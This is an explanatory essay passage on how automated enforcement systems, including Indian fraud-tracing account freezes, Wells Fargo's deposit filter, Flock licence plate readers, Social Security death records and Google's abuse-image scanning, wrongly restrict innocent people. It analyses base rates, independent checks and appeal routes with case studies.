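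### Layers nine and ten in India

India traces disputed money through many layers of transfers. Its home ministry runs the Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System, a platform that connects police forces, banks and payment companies. When a victim files a complaint, the platform automatically follows the money from account to account and marks as much of the disputed amount as it can find.

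*Problem With CFCFRMS* (Kushwaha, 2026) describes an architecture firm in Kochi, in southern India, that lost the use of more than ₹1.35 million in two accounts after a man in Gujarat complained of fraud and the cyber police in Mumbai acted on it. The CFCFRMS platform had flagged two transactions in layers 9 and 10 of the trail. One was an advance from a genuine client and the other was a transfer from the firm's own account. The bank would not show the firm the order, and the police did not answer calls or emails. This is a lawyer's description of his own client's case, but court rulings from several states describe similar events.

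Ritesh Yadav, a construction businessman, received ₹36,000 (a few hundred dollars) of disputed money in one account. Police in Karnataka directed a freeze, which extended to his accounts at several banks. In August 2026 the Allahabad High Court ordered the bank to unfreeze the account and hold only the disputed ₹36,000. According to Upadhyay (2026), in *Cyber Fraud*, the court relied on its February ruling that police must state the amount they want held and cannot ask a bank to block the entire account.

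A land-records official in Himachal Pradesh lost access to his entire salary account after he won ₹21,000 on a gaming app. Hindustan Times' *Cybercrime probe* reported that complaints in two other states had led to the freeze. He could not pay his rent or his children's school expenses, and he was close to defaulting on his loan. On 30 October the state's High Court left the lien in place and released the rest of the money, according to The Tribune's *Freeze bank accounts with care and compassion* (2026). The judge noted that nothing indicated he was a suspect.

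Other courts have reached much the same position:

- The Delhi High Court held that a customer's offence is not by itself a lawful reason to freeze a merchant's accounts.
- The Rajasthan High Court issued guidelines in August 2026 against "indiscriminate" freezing, as Prasad (2026), in *Rajasthan High Court Issues Guidelines To Combat Blanket Freezing Of Bank Accounts*, reported. The ordinary course should be to hold the amount in question and leave the rest usable, according to Thyagarajan, in *Rajasthan High Court lays down rules to prevent indiscriminate freezing*.
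- The Madhya Pradesh High Court had a bank move a disputed ₹201,000 into a fixed deposit, which the customer may withdraw if the police do not act within three months, according to The Indian Express' *Unfreeze woman's bank account barring Rs 2 lakh 'linked to fraud'* (2026).

The Kerala High Court (2026), citing its own decisions going back several years, has consistently limited liens to the requested amount, provided the bank itself has no suspicion about the account. Yet similar cases keep arriving. *Kerala High Court Allows Cybercrime Victim To Use Bank Account* (Jennath, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the same court allowed a cybercrime victim to operate and close her own account, which her bank had frozen over a request for ₹11.6 million. The Allahabad court said that such petitions had "flooded" it. Each ruling helps the person who could afford to sue, but does less to change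 the next request, which may come from a police force in another state.

The home ministry tried to fix the practice on 2 January 2026 with a standard operating procedure for police and banks. Kushwaha says a dispute over as little as ₹10 had routinely frozen whole accounts. Under the new procedure, the default is a lien on only the disputed sum. For frauds below ₹50,000, it allows refunds without a court order, and banks must lift a hold after 90 days if no judicial order supports it. Account holders can complain to a district police officer and then appeal to higher levels. But the procedure has no statutory force, and banks have tended to comply with old-style requests for a full freeze. Above ₹50,000 there is no comparable time limit, so a hold can last as long as the investigation.

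A time limit might have helped a builder in Lucknow. He says his son clicked on a criminal's link and gave away identity details, which the criminal used to defraud others. Business Standard's *Allahabad HC flags indefinite freezing of bank accounts after cyber fraud* reports that the builder told the police in 2020 and was still asking a court to release his accounts in November 2026. The banks told the court that they had stopped the freezing because the cyber police had sent no instructions, so the builder and his banks apparently disagreed about whether a restriction existed.

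In August 2026 India's Supreme Court gave the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, four weeks to prepare a procedure for mule accounts (Saxena, 2026, *SC Asks RBI To Frame SOP For Handling Mule Accounts*). *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (Panda, 2026) describes the resulting draft. Banks would immediately hold any transaction of ₹1,000 or more that their monitoring systems, including AI tools, flag as suspected mule activity. They would have to tell the customer at once and give reasons. The customer would have 20 days to explain, and the bank would then have 10 days to decide. If the bank was not satisfied, it would refer the case to the police. Without an official instruction, the hold would end within 60 days of its start. Banks could hold a whole account only as a last resort.

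The draft would give customers the notice that the home ministry's procedure left out. Sixty days is still much longer than Thailand's one working day, and at a threshold of ₹1,000 the monitoring systems could flag a very large number of ordinary payments. The draft remains a proposal, with a planned start in April 2027. On 30 November the government told the Supreme Court it expected comments on the central bank's procedures before 14 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital fraud*.

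### Wells Fargo's fraud filter

Innocent customers can lose access to their money even when nobody is tracing funds between accounts. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, announced that the bank Wells Fargo had frozen more than one million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. The CFPB's *What's ahead for Wells Fargo and its customers* explains that suspicion about a single deposit was enough to freeze an account. Customers could not reach any of the money in their accounts for an average of at least two weeks. The practice ran from 2011 to October 2016 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2022).

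The $3.7 billion that news reports often cite for this case is the total for the whole settlement. CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2022) lists more than $2 billion in redress and a $1.7 billion penalty, which also cover violations involving car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees.

The CFPB's main objection was that Wells Fargo could have used lesser restraints. The order prohibited the bank from freezing an account when a narrower measure, such as holding the suspicious deposit, would prevent further fraud, according to *What we can learn from the CFPB's record $3.7 billion judgment*, by the consultancy Klaros. Klaros complained that the regulator had never said how many false alarms make a filter "faulty". That complaint is fair, but the false-alarm rate matters less if the bank holds only the deposit, because wrongly holding a $200 cheque does far less damage than also locking up the customer's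 wages. The CFPB has since terminated the order, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo*.

### What fast freezing recovers

Fraud victims also have a strong claim to the protection these systems offer. India's platform had blocked more than ₹71 billion by late 2025 in response to over 2.3 million complaints, or about ₹31,000 per complaint, according to NewsMeter's *Digital fraud*. Reported losses over six years came to about ₹530 billion, so if the two figures cover roughly the same period, the platform stopped about 13% of the money. In Thailand, authorities froze 31,216 mule accounts used for cryptocurrency in 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *SEC cracks down on 30,000 mule accounts laundering money via crypto* (2025). The accounts held 229 million baht, an average of about 7,300 baht each. The low average could mean most of the money had already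 gone, though closing a mule account also stops criminals from using it on the next victim.

Blocking stolen money does not return it to victims. *Supreme Court tightens rules to curb 'digital arrests'* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that India's attorney general told the court in August 2026 that the government's restoration scheme had returned more than ₹180 million. The case concerned "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as police or judges, so the figure may not cover all frauds, but it is a tiny fraction of the ₹71 billion blocked. The Supreme Court's November order that banks pay out within 48 hours of a refund decision suggests that victims have also waited too long. The blocked total may also include money like the Kochi firm's, which would count as a success in the statistics even if its owner had earned it honestly.

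Complaints about digital arrests fell from 123,672 in 2024 to about 58,000 in 2025, and to 16,377 in the first half of 2026. Freezing may have contributed, but police and regulators took many other steps over the same period, and the figures don't separate their effects.

Even so, requiring a hearing before every freeze would be a mistake. Notice would give a thief time to empty the account, and an innocent person can get held money back, while stolen money that has left the country can rarely be recovered. Instead, as with the Robodebt debts, a bank should need stronger evidence to hold more money or to hold it for longer. If holding a traced sum for four hours does a tenth as much harm when wrong as it does good when right, the same formula gives a required probability of guilt of just over 9%. For a two-week lockout that does three times as much harm when wrong as good when right, the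 required probability is 75%, and a payment nine layers down a trail is rarely strong enough evidence to reach it.

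## How a mistaken record becomes an armed stop

Most of the money-trail freezes in Thailand and India began with accurate payment records. With automated licence plate readers, the record itself is often wrong, and armed police act on it. A reader is a camera with software that reads the plates of passing vehicles and compares them with a list. American police mount these cameras on poles and in patrol cars. Flock Safety, a main supplier, counts 20 billion vehicles passing its cameras every month, according to FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*.

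### From a photograph to a police stop

The camera photographs a plate and records the time and place. Software reads the characters and compares them with a hotlist, a list of plates, names or accounts that triggers an alert when an entry is matched. The alert appears on a screen in a patrol car or dispatch centre, and officers decide whether to stop the vehicle.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes these steps in one large force. Los Angeles police use three hotlists, one each from the state, the county sheriff and their own department. A stolen car stays on the state's list until someone finds it and the agency that listed it removes the entry. Entries that city officers add by hand expire after three days, but the sheriff's entries don't expire automatically. An officer can't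 tell from the alert alone whether the plate belongs to a stolen car, a suspected felon or a missing person. Officers have to look that up, and department policy is to "attempt to verify" a record before making a stop. They often then make a "high-risk" stop, calling for backup, air support and a supervisor, drawing their weapons and ordering people out of the vehicle.

In the simplest error, the software misreads a character on a license plate. Dirt and plate frames can cause this, as can the similarity between 0 and O. In April 2024 a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 as a 2, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). A careful look at the plate should have revealed the mistake, but officers detained the innocent driver at gunpoint, set their dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

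Checking the plate doesn't prevent a mistaken stop if the hotlist is wrong or out of date, as it was when police stopped drivers in re-rented Hertz cars. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes how officers held Brian Hofer at gunpoint in 2018 while he and his brother were driving to their parents' house for Thanksgiving. Hofer's rental car had previously been stolen, and police had failed to update the hotlist after recovering it.

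Police can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct match. A camera can show that a car was on a road, but not who was driving or what they did there. Blaze Media's *Welcome to the new traffic stop, where it's your word against AI's* (2026) describes how police accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a parcel because Flock cameras had recorded her car in the area. She had been on her way to her tailor. In Florida, Lindsey Isaacs spent 13 days in jail after a camera photographed her black Dodge Durango three miles from a fatal crash. Police have made similar mistakes in arrests based on face recognition.

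### Four police cars in Plymouth, Minnesota

In June 2026, a crew photographing a Jaguar Land Rover vehicle in the Los Angeles area misplaced one of its license plates, a New Jersey manufacturer's plate numbered 34 03 DTM. The middle two digits on the plate are much smaller than the other characters. That same week, Joel Feder, a car journalist in Plymouth, Minnesota, was test-driving a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM.

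The company reported the plate as lost. Police file lost plates as stolen because whoever finds one may put it on another car, as Feder explained in The Drive's *I Reported on Flock’s Cameras. Now I’m One of the System’s Mistakes*. On 24 June someone entered the plate in the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database for police forces across the country. The person typed "34 DTM", and the database accepted the incomplete number.

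Accounts differ on who made the entry. In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, Feder originally named the Los Angeles Police Department, as the Plymouth officers had. He later traced the entry to the Lost Hills station of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, near Malibu. The Sheriff's Department had not answered his questions by mid-July. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* also names the Sheriff's Department, but relies largely on Feder's reporting. The correction is probably right, though it comes mainly from one reporter.

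On 26 June, Flock cameras in Plymouth matched the Range Rover to the entry. An officer looked for it but couldn't find it because Feder kept it in his garage. On Sunday 28 June, another alert came as he turned into a Kohl's department store car park. Officers found the car and watched Feder and his wife return to it. When he had reversed about two feet, four police cars boxed him in and an officer shouted, "Are you armed?!" FOX 9 reported that the officers kept their hands on their holsters but never drew their guns. They patted Feder down and questioned the couple separately.

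Feder showed the officers his paperwork, and they checked the vehicle identification number (VIN), which identifies the car regardless of its plate. The VIN came back clean. He then got someone from Jaguar Land Rover on the phone, and an officer spoke to them for about 10 minutes and learned what had gone wrong. The stop lasted an hour or slightly more.

At first Feder thought the camera had missed the small digits, and FOX 9 described the error as a misread. Flock's chief communications officer, Josh Thomas, denied this, saying that the software had matched the characters in the search and would have alerted police even if the 10 had been full size. Bruce Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes Thomas's explanation that police want such alerts because they sometimes have only part of a plate to go on. If Thomas is right, the stop resulted from a bad entry and a loose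 matching rule, and a better camera would not have prevented it. His account is plausible because the 10 was clearly legible in the photograph that an officer showed Feder.

Partial matching is useful when a witness remembers only part of a plate and the police know that it is incomplete. In Plymouth, the officers had no indication that the software had matched only five of the seven characters, although a person comparing the photograph with the listed number could have seen it.

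Flock and the police each had a point about who should have caught the mistake. Flock told FOX 9 that an alert should not be "the whole basis for a stop" and that officers should verify the plate independently. Thomas said the officers could have typed 34 10 DTM. Plymouth's police chief, Eric Fadden, told Feder that the officers had missed the 10 and that he would have too, because American plates come in more than 8,000 formats. His department added that an officer checking the plate by hand would have received the same information from the national database. That may be true, but only because the officer would probably have left out the 10, as the clerk in California did. Thomas apologised to Feder and called Feder's suggestion that Flock mark partial matches "fair feedback".

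### Why the local police could not correct the entry

By the end of the stop, the Plymouth police knew the entry was wrong, but only the agency that had made it could change it. They could clear the plate in their own system. Flock also offers "suppression", which stops alerts for an entry, but only for the department that requests it. In The Drive's *Flock’s CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, said the company did not want to make such decisions for other cities.

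An officer told Feder to drive straight home and leave the car there, because cameras in the next town could flag him again. The officer thought police in Minneapolis would have approached him with guns drawn. He also said that police had been tracking four other cars in Minnesota that week because their plates fitted the same pattern.

In July, police in Nebraska stopped another motoring journalist, Tim Esterdahl, in a Range Rover Sport with the plate 34 08 DTM. By then Jaguar Land Rover had told journalists that only one plate was missing. A replacement for Esterdahl's plate had reached the company's regional fleet office the day before, but nobody had fitted it yet. Esterdahl (2026), in *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop*, says the officer behaved as he should have. The VIN check, which had helped to clear Feder, made this stop longer because the car had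 never been sold or registered in the normal way, so its VIN didn't appear in the police database.

The Institute for Justice dates this stop to June, but July is more likely because Esterdahl's article, published on 15 July, mentions the news coverage of Feder's case. The carmaker, Flock, the Plymouth police and many Americans knew that the Nebraska officer's alert was wrong, but he could not have learned this from the database. By mid-July, Feder believed that somebody had corrected the entry, but he had no proof.

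Langley blames the FBI's database, which he says gives other departments no way to send corrections. He would let any department challenge an entry, which would then be deleted unless the agency that made it defended it within perhaps a day or a week. He also wants entries to expire after seven or 30 days unless investigators renew them, a rule Flock already applies to hotlists that departments create in its system. The challenge rule might have saved Esterdahl 90 minutes. An expiry date would not have helped Feder, because the entry was only four days old when police surrounded him.

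### How "possibly" becomes "stolen"

The facts behind the Plymouth alert were weak. A company had lost a plate, which someone might have found and been using, and a car in Minnesota had a plate that resembled part of it. A recording in CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen* confirms that the officer at Kohl's told Feder his plate was "registered as stolen". He was accurately reporting what his screen showed. At each earlier step, a person or program had replaced a doubtful statement with a firmer one, and no one at a later step had a reason to ask about the doubt.

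Langley said that Flock's software estimates its confidence in each character it reads, and that it would not send an alert if its confidence in one of them were, say, only 80%. He declined to reveal the threshold. Unless the screen also displays the score, the officer can't distinguish an alert that barely passed from one that passed easily. The score also covers only the reading of the plate. Even a justified confidence of 99% in every character on Feder's Range Rover would not have shown whether the clerk in California had typed the right number.

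The same loss of doubt affected the decision to box the car in. Fadden said that a stolen plate is a felony matter and that, statistically, the driver would be armed and would try to flee. But such statistics describe people who really have stolen a car or a plate. If half of them carried guns and one alert in ten were right, only one in 20 drivers whom police stopped on an alert would be an armed thief. That risk would still be enough to make an officer cautious, but it is much lower than one in two.

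Many readers asked Feder why an officer had not walked up and talked to him. A conversation would have done much less harm if the alert was wrong, so it would have required less certainty under the formula used for Robodebt. But it would also have put the officer in more danger if the alert was right. The police can't weigh these risks properly without some idea of how often their alerts are right, which they can't get from the word "stolen".

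### Why most alerts can be wrong

In an illustrative example, cameras make 580,000 reads, of which 58 are of vehicles that police actually want. The cameras flag all 58. Of the other 579,942 reads, 0.1% falsely match the hotlist because of a misread or a bad entry. That gives about 580 false alerts, so only 58 of 638 alerts, or about 9%, are correct. As in the example of screening Hertz rentals, most alerts are false because the base rate is low, here one in 10,000.

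A check before the stop might keep 95% of the true alerts and only 5% of the false ones if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the reader or the list. A check that tends to make the same mistakes might also keep 95% of the true alerts, but let through 80% of the false ones.

| Check before the stop (illustrative rates) | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
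| None | 58 | 580 | 9% |
| One with the same blind spot | 55 | 464 | 11% |
| One independent check | 55 | 29 | 66% |
| Two independent checks | 52 | 1 or 2 | 97% |

The difference comes from how much more often each check keeps a true alert than a false one. Without a check, there is one true alert for every ten false ones. The independent check keeps true alerts 19 times as often as false ones (95% divided by 5%), which raises the ratio to 19 true alerts for every ten false ones. The check with the shared blind spot keeps true alerts only about 1.2 times as often, so the ratio hardly changes, even when two people carry it out conscientiously.

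If a wrongful armed stop does three times as much harm as a rightful one does good, a vehicle must be at least 75% likely to be wanted to justify a stop. In this example, reaching that probability takes a second independent check, which also lets about six of the 58 wanted vehicles go.

Whether a check is independent depends on where the error came from. Reading the physical plate is a good test for a misread, as in Toledo, because the officer doesn't rely on the camera. It can't reveal that a complete entry is outdated, since the plate really is on the list. Hofer, who now runs a group that campaigns against government overreach, made this point when he told CBS News that manual verification is necessary but not sufficient. Running the plate through the same database again doesn't help either. Catching an outdated entry requires a source that doesn't depend on the list, such as the car's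 owner or the original theft report.

### How accurate the readers are

Flock's own accuracy figures vary. FOX 9 and the Institute for Justice report the company's claim that its cameras accurately capture 93% of plates, while Thomas told The Drive that the system was 99% accurate. The figures could both be true if 99% refers to single characters and 93% to whole plates, though this is a guess. A program that reads each character correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, will read a seven-character plate correctly about 93% of the time.

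Neither figure gives the share of alerts that are right. The Drive calculated that 1% of 20 billion reads would be 200 million errors a month, but most misread plates match nothing on a hotlist and so trigger no alert. Langley raised the same objection and said the rate of false alerts was more relevant. According to him, officers doubt fewer than one alert in a million.

The Roseville Police Department in California, however, examined 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024 and reports that 1,011 of them, or 71%, were misreads. If misreads made up fewer than one alert in a million, Flock would have had to send over a billion alerts to produce Roseville's 1,011. Carscoops (2026) reports that Flock engineers worked to fix recurring accuracy problems there, so the software may have improved since. Langley may also be counting something narrower, such as doubts that officers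 formally record. Even so, his figure is hard to believe as the misread rate for alerts that police receive.

Roseville's cameras also failed to alert police to some wanted vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

None of Roseville's misreads led to a stop or an arrest, by the department's own count. This is plausible because its rules require a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the listed plate and ask the agency that listed it whether police still want the vehicle. An officer must then see the physical plate and read the number back to the dispatcher. These checks for misreads are largely independent, and they evidently worked even though the alerts were poor.

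They would be weaker against an entry like "34 DTM". A dispatcher might have noticed the extra 10 in the photograph, which the Plymouth officers missed. But if the dispatcher had asked the agency in California, a clerk there could have found the same entry on file and confirmed it in good faith. Roseville classes the other 416 alerts as correct matches, which shows that the cameras read the plates correctly but not that every car was stolen.

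### Counting the people stopped

The most widely reported figure comes from the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General. It found that between 1 August and 30 September 2025, officers accepted 161 plate-reader alerts for stolen cars as accurate plate matches, but later investigation determined that the vehicles were not stolen. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported this as police pulling over 161 innocent people, but the Inspector General did not count how many of the investigations involved stopping a driver. Officers might have cleared some of the cars by checking a computer, or found them parked.

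The number of people stopped could therefore be lower than 161. It could also be higher, because the data cover only the cameras inside patrol cars. Police did not record the outcomes of alerts from roof-mounted cameras in a form the Inspector General could use. If an officer selected no outcome, the software recorded "no action taken", and 4,575 of the 5,911 plates were in that category. The categories also overlap, since the first three the Inspector General lists add up to more than 5,911. The office warned that the data were neither complete nor accurate as a measure of what officers did.

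Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* used the same numbers to report a 32.3% error rate for Flock's cameras. The Inspector General gave no such rate, and the alerts came from cameras made by another company, Axon. The percentage apparently comes from dividing the 161 cars that were not stolen by the total of those and the 337 that police recovered. It is a reasonable rough estimate of how often the list was wrong when an officer followed up and recorded a result, but it doesn't measure how well any camera reads plates. In its response to the Inspector General's findings, which 404 Media quoted, the police department said the mistakes generally happened because other forces or vehicle owners were slow to clear a plate. If so, many of these drivers were in the same position as the Hertz customers in re-rented cars.

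The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, has collected cases from news reports and court records. Its article describes at least 27 since 2018, and the attached list, which it has continued to update, contains 37. The collection leaves out readers mounted on vehicles, so it would not include cases like the Los Angeles alerts. About a third of the cases in the article involved machine errors. In the rest, people had entered wrong information or misinterpreted the data. In nearly two-thirds of all the cases in the article, officers pointed guns at innocent people before discovering the mistake.

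This collection is good evidence that such stops happen and of how they happen, but it can't establish how common they are. The institute believes it has missed many cases, which seems right, because most people who are delayed for ten minutes don't call a journalist or a lawyer. For the same reason, the share of stops at gunpoint is probably lower than in the collection. One of the 37 entries is Roseville's batch of 1,427 alerts rather than a stop. CBS News separately verified more than a dozen wrongful stops, some of which are also in the collection.

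Oak Park, Illinois, offers a better measure because it published regular reports on what happened after alerts. The institute found that in a typical period, problems with the data led police to release the drivers in a third or more of the stops that Flock alerts had prompted. Oak Park is one small town, and it ended its contract in August 2025, but this figure is a share of stops, which a driver would want to know and almost no other police force publishes.

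### What the police gain

The readers also help police find stolen cars and dangerous people. San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) credits them with a critical role in 208 arrests in a year and in the recovery of about $3 million in property, including 223 stolen vehicles and 10 firearms. They also helped officers locate a missing man with dementia. In Los Angeles, alerts led to 74 arrests in two months, in addition to the 337 recovered vehicles. Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that produced those arrests. The head of the Fraternal Order of Police, a large police organisation, told CBS News that readers matter most when a life is in immediate danger, such as during an abduction.

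These benefits are real, but their size is hard to measure. Police would have found some of the cars without a reader, and the departments' totals do not separate those from the rest. Langley says Flock helped solve more than a million crimes last year. Johnny Nhan, a criminologist at Texas Christian University who worked on one of the company's studies, told 404 Media that police records were "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis. Oak Park's oversight board found no evidence that Flock's readers had played a meaningful role in any investigation in the town.

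Better checks need not reduce the benefits by much. In the illustrative example, the independent check removes 95% of the false alerts and loses only about three of the 58 true ones. In Oakland, California, by contrast, Flock cameras produced more than 1.09 million hotlist alerts in 2025, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. More than 620,000 of them, about 1,700 a day, concerned stolen vehicles or plates. Many were probably repeat sightings of the same cars, but the police still could not keep up and left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off.

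## When losing access also removes the means to object

Joel Feder cleared himself in about an hour because he had his paperwork and a working phone, and someone at Jaguar Land Rover answered his call. In other enforcement chains, the restriction takes such things away. People may use one identity number, online account or device for dozens of purposes, so restricting it restricts them all. They then tend to need some of the blocked services to prove the mistake.

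Backups can disappear in the same way. Suppose a bank lets a customer who forgets her password back in through either her email or her phone, and each has a one in 100 chance of being unavailable on any given day. If the two fail independently, she loses both on one day in 10,000. If one company provides both and closes them together, she loses both on one day in 100, so what she thinks is a backup gives her no extra protection.

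### Living people in the death records

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and issues the numbers that Americans use to identify themselves to employers, banks and the tax office. It also shares its list of deaths, the Death Master File, with other agencies and outside organisations, which check people against it to prevent fraud.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) posted about 5.6 million death records in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of them (0.22%, or about 34 a day) were wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026). Some errors happen when a technician types the wrong number from a genuine death report, and others when a relative, a bank or another agency reports the death of someone who is alive.

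The error rate for new reports may be higher. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025) puts the number of deaths reported each year at just over three million, so the 5.6 million presumably includes many old deaths that SSA recorded late. If nearly all the errors came from the three million new reports, about 0.4% of those were wrong. Both rates leave out people whose records SSA hasn't yet corrected.

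A false entry stops the person's benefits. SSA may also take back money it has already paid, and the person can lose Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, as ThinkAdvisor's *Wrongly Declared Dead* (2025) explains. Brookings' *Immigrants and the Social Security death master file* also lists frozen bank accounts and declined credit cards. SSA tells people to correct the record by contacting a local office and bringing an original, unexpired form of identification, but someone in a care home may have let her passport and driving licence expire years ago. If SSA corrects the record, it can give her a letter confirming the error, but she may have to show it herself to the other organisations that received the false entry automatically.

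Social Security News' *Four Times?* (2026), a blog post quoting the television station Fox 4, describes Helen Cvik, 94, whom the Social Security Administration (SSA) has declared dead four times since 2017, including twice in 2025. SSA resolved the first two cases quickly but never explained them. In February 2026 the latest one was still unresolved, and her family faced a $5,000 bill for her insurance, prescriptions and assisted living. Correcting her record evidently did not fix whatever kept causing the error. Judging by the title of the Inspector General's audit, SSA employees did not always document why they removed a false death report, which makes such causes harder to find.

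More than 99% of the entries in the death file are right, so a bank clerk who sees a match has good reason to believe it. But that figure doesn't apply once somebody calls to say she is alive, because the caller is either a living person with a false entry or a thief using a dead person's identity. Suppose all 12,504 living people in the file call their banks, and thieves try to use one in every 1,000 of the other identities, or about 5,600. Then roughly 69% of the callers are telling the truth. The clerk should still ask for proof, but shouldn't start by assuming that the caller is probably lying.

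### Listing immigrants as dead on purpose

In April 2025, SSA deliberately added 6,231 living people to its death records, as the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) confirmed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden. SSA's acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, directed the change after the Department of Homeland Security reported that these people's parole, a temporary permission to stay in the country, had ended. The White House told CBS News that the aim was to encourage immigrants to "self-deport". Like the red health codes in Henan, this was misuse of a coupling, because officials knew the entries were false and wanted the consequences.

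Nearly three dozen of the immigrants got their records restored by going to an SSA office and proving they were alive, according to a Washington Post report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025). In early June SSA removed the death entries for the whole group. Later that month it put a special indicator on their records instead, and the system banks use to check Social Security numbers listed them as "unverified", which could still cause them trouble with a bank.

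Jeremiah Schofield, a former SSA executive, alleged in June 2026 that Homeland Security had sent a second list, of 2.7 million people. *Blumenthal and Warren Demand Information on Alarming Whistleblower Disclosure*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, reports his claim that a member of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, expected the people listed either to leave the country or to go to a Social Security office for help, where staff would send them to Homeland Security to be detained. If this is true, the plan was to use the appeal procedure as a trap, and even somebody with a perfect case would have been wise not to appeal.

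This remains an allegation about a plan. Schofield says SSA had not marked the 2.7 million as dead by the time he left in October 2025. SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, replied that the agency hadn't marked living people as dead, as reported in FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026). His reply is consistent with Schofield's account of the larger list, but it can't be right about the smaller one, which SSA confirmed to the Inspector General. Brookings considers it almost certain that such listings will also include some citizens and permanent residents by mistake, and for them the escalation would be unintended.

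### The father who lost his Google account

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes the case of a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, who photographed his toddler's swollen penis in February 2021 to track the problem. His wife called a nurse, who asked for pictures before a video appointment. Mark's phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers, and Google's software, which looks for abuse images not previously catalogued, flagged them. A human moderator would then have reviewed them. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs.

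He lost his email, his contacts and the photographs of his son's first years. His phone plan was also with Google, so he lost his number. Other companies sent security codes to that number or to his email address, so he could not sign in to his accounts with them either.

Google also reported suspected abuse to a national clearinghouse, as the law requires, and San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in Mark's account. The investigator tried to contact Mark, but neither his phone number nor his email address worked. He cleared Mark anyway, because the police had all of Google's information about him and could see that no crime had occurred. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter ten months later. Under Robodebt, his failure to reply would have counted against him, because not replying was enough for a debt to be raised.

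Mark could still appeal after losing the account. He filled in Google's form within days and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason. He appealed again with the police report, also without success. A Google manager later told the newspaper that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and had found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it was probably of his wife and son one morning. He couldn't check because the video was in the account. A lawsuit would have cost about $7,000, and he decided against it.

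The same thing happened a day later to another father, Cassio, in Houston. He was buying a house at the time and asked his mortgage broker to use a different email address. The broker was suspicious until Cassio's estate agent vouched for him, so a harmless response to one restriction nearly caused him trouble elsewhere. Police cleared Cassio too, but Google would not restore his account.

The newspaper found two such cases, while Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. If 99.9% of those decisions were right, about 270 people were in Mark's position. Nobody outside Google can say whether the real number is higher or lower, and people accused of this have an obvious reason to keep quiet.

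*Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023) reports that Google changed its appeals process late in 2022. A mother in Colorado, whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked, got her account back after four months, but only once The New York Times had raised her case. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that neither father recovered his account, although one retrieved some of the data that Google had given the police. Google's help page *Your account is disabled* still warns that some violations have a maximum number of appeals and that users may be unable to download their data after the most serious ones.

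### Banks that close accounts without a reason

Mark knew what Google suspected, but bank customers often don't know what their bank suspects. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, an inquiry with the news agency AFP, describes two people whose banks closed or blocked their accounts without explanation. Koffi Agodjro, an imam in France, was serving as a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics when he discovered that the bank had closed his mosque's account. Atilio Andrade ran a small business in Valencia, Spain, that sent money abroad for customers. After his first bank blocked his accounts, he moved to a second, which froze his new accounts almost immediately.

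Andrade took months to learn that the second bank had mistakenly labelled his money transfers as currency exchange, which banks treat as high-risk. He could have refuted that in one meeting if somebody had told him, but the dispute lasted two years. Some of this silence is legally required, because money-laundering law generally forbids banks to tell a customer that they have reported a suspicion about him. This keeps criminals from learning what gave them away, but it also means an honest customer can't point out the mistake.

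It is not certain that software caused either closure. Andrade's first bank denied using artificial intelligence to close accounts. AlgorithmWatch then obtained compliance documents showing that the bank used automated systems to detect suspicious operations, and the bank replied that a person always had the final say. That may well be true, since a compliance officer at La Banque Postale said that banks in Paris alone employ 17,000 to 20,000 people to assess such alerts. But a former insider told AlgorithmWatch that investigators prefer to be cautious because they may be blamed if a customer they cleared turns out to be a money launderer.

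Under European Union law, a central bank can require a bank to open an account for someone whom other banks have refused. AlgorithmWatch describes these accounts as lacking even debit cards and transfers. That seems too pessimistic for individuals, because the EU's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 requires a consumer's basic account to include both. But the directive doesn't protect businesses, and it requires banks to refuse anyone whose account would break the money-laundering rules. This fallback is therefore weakest for people whom a bank wrongly suspects of laundering.

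### Cars and phones that lenders can switch off

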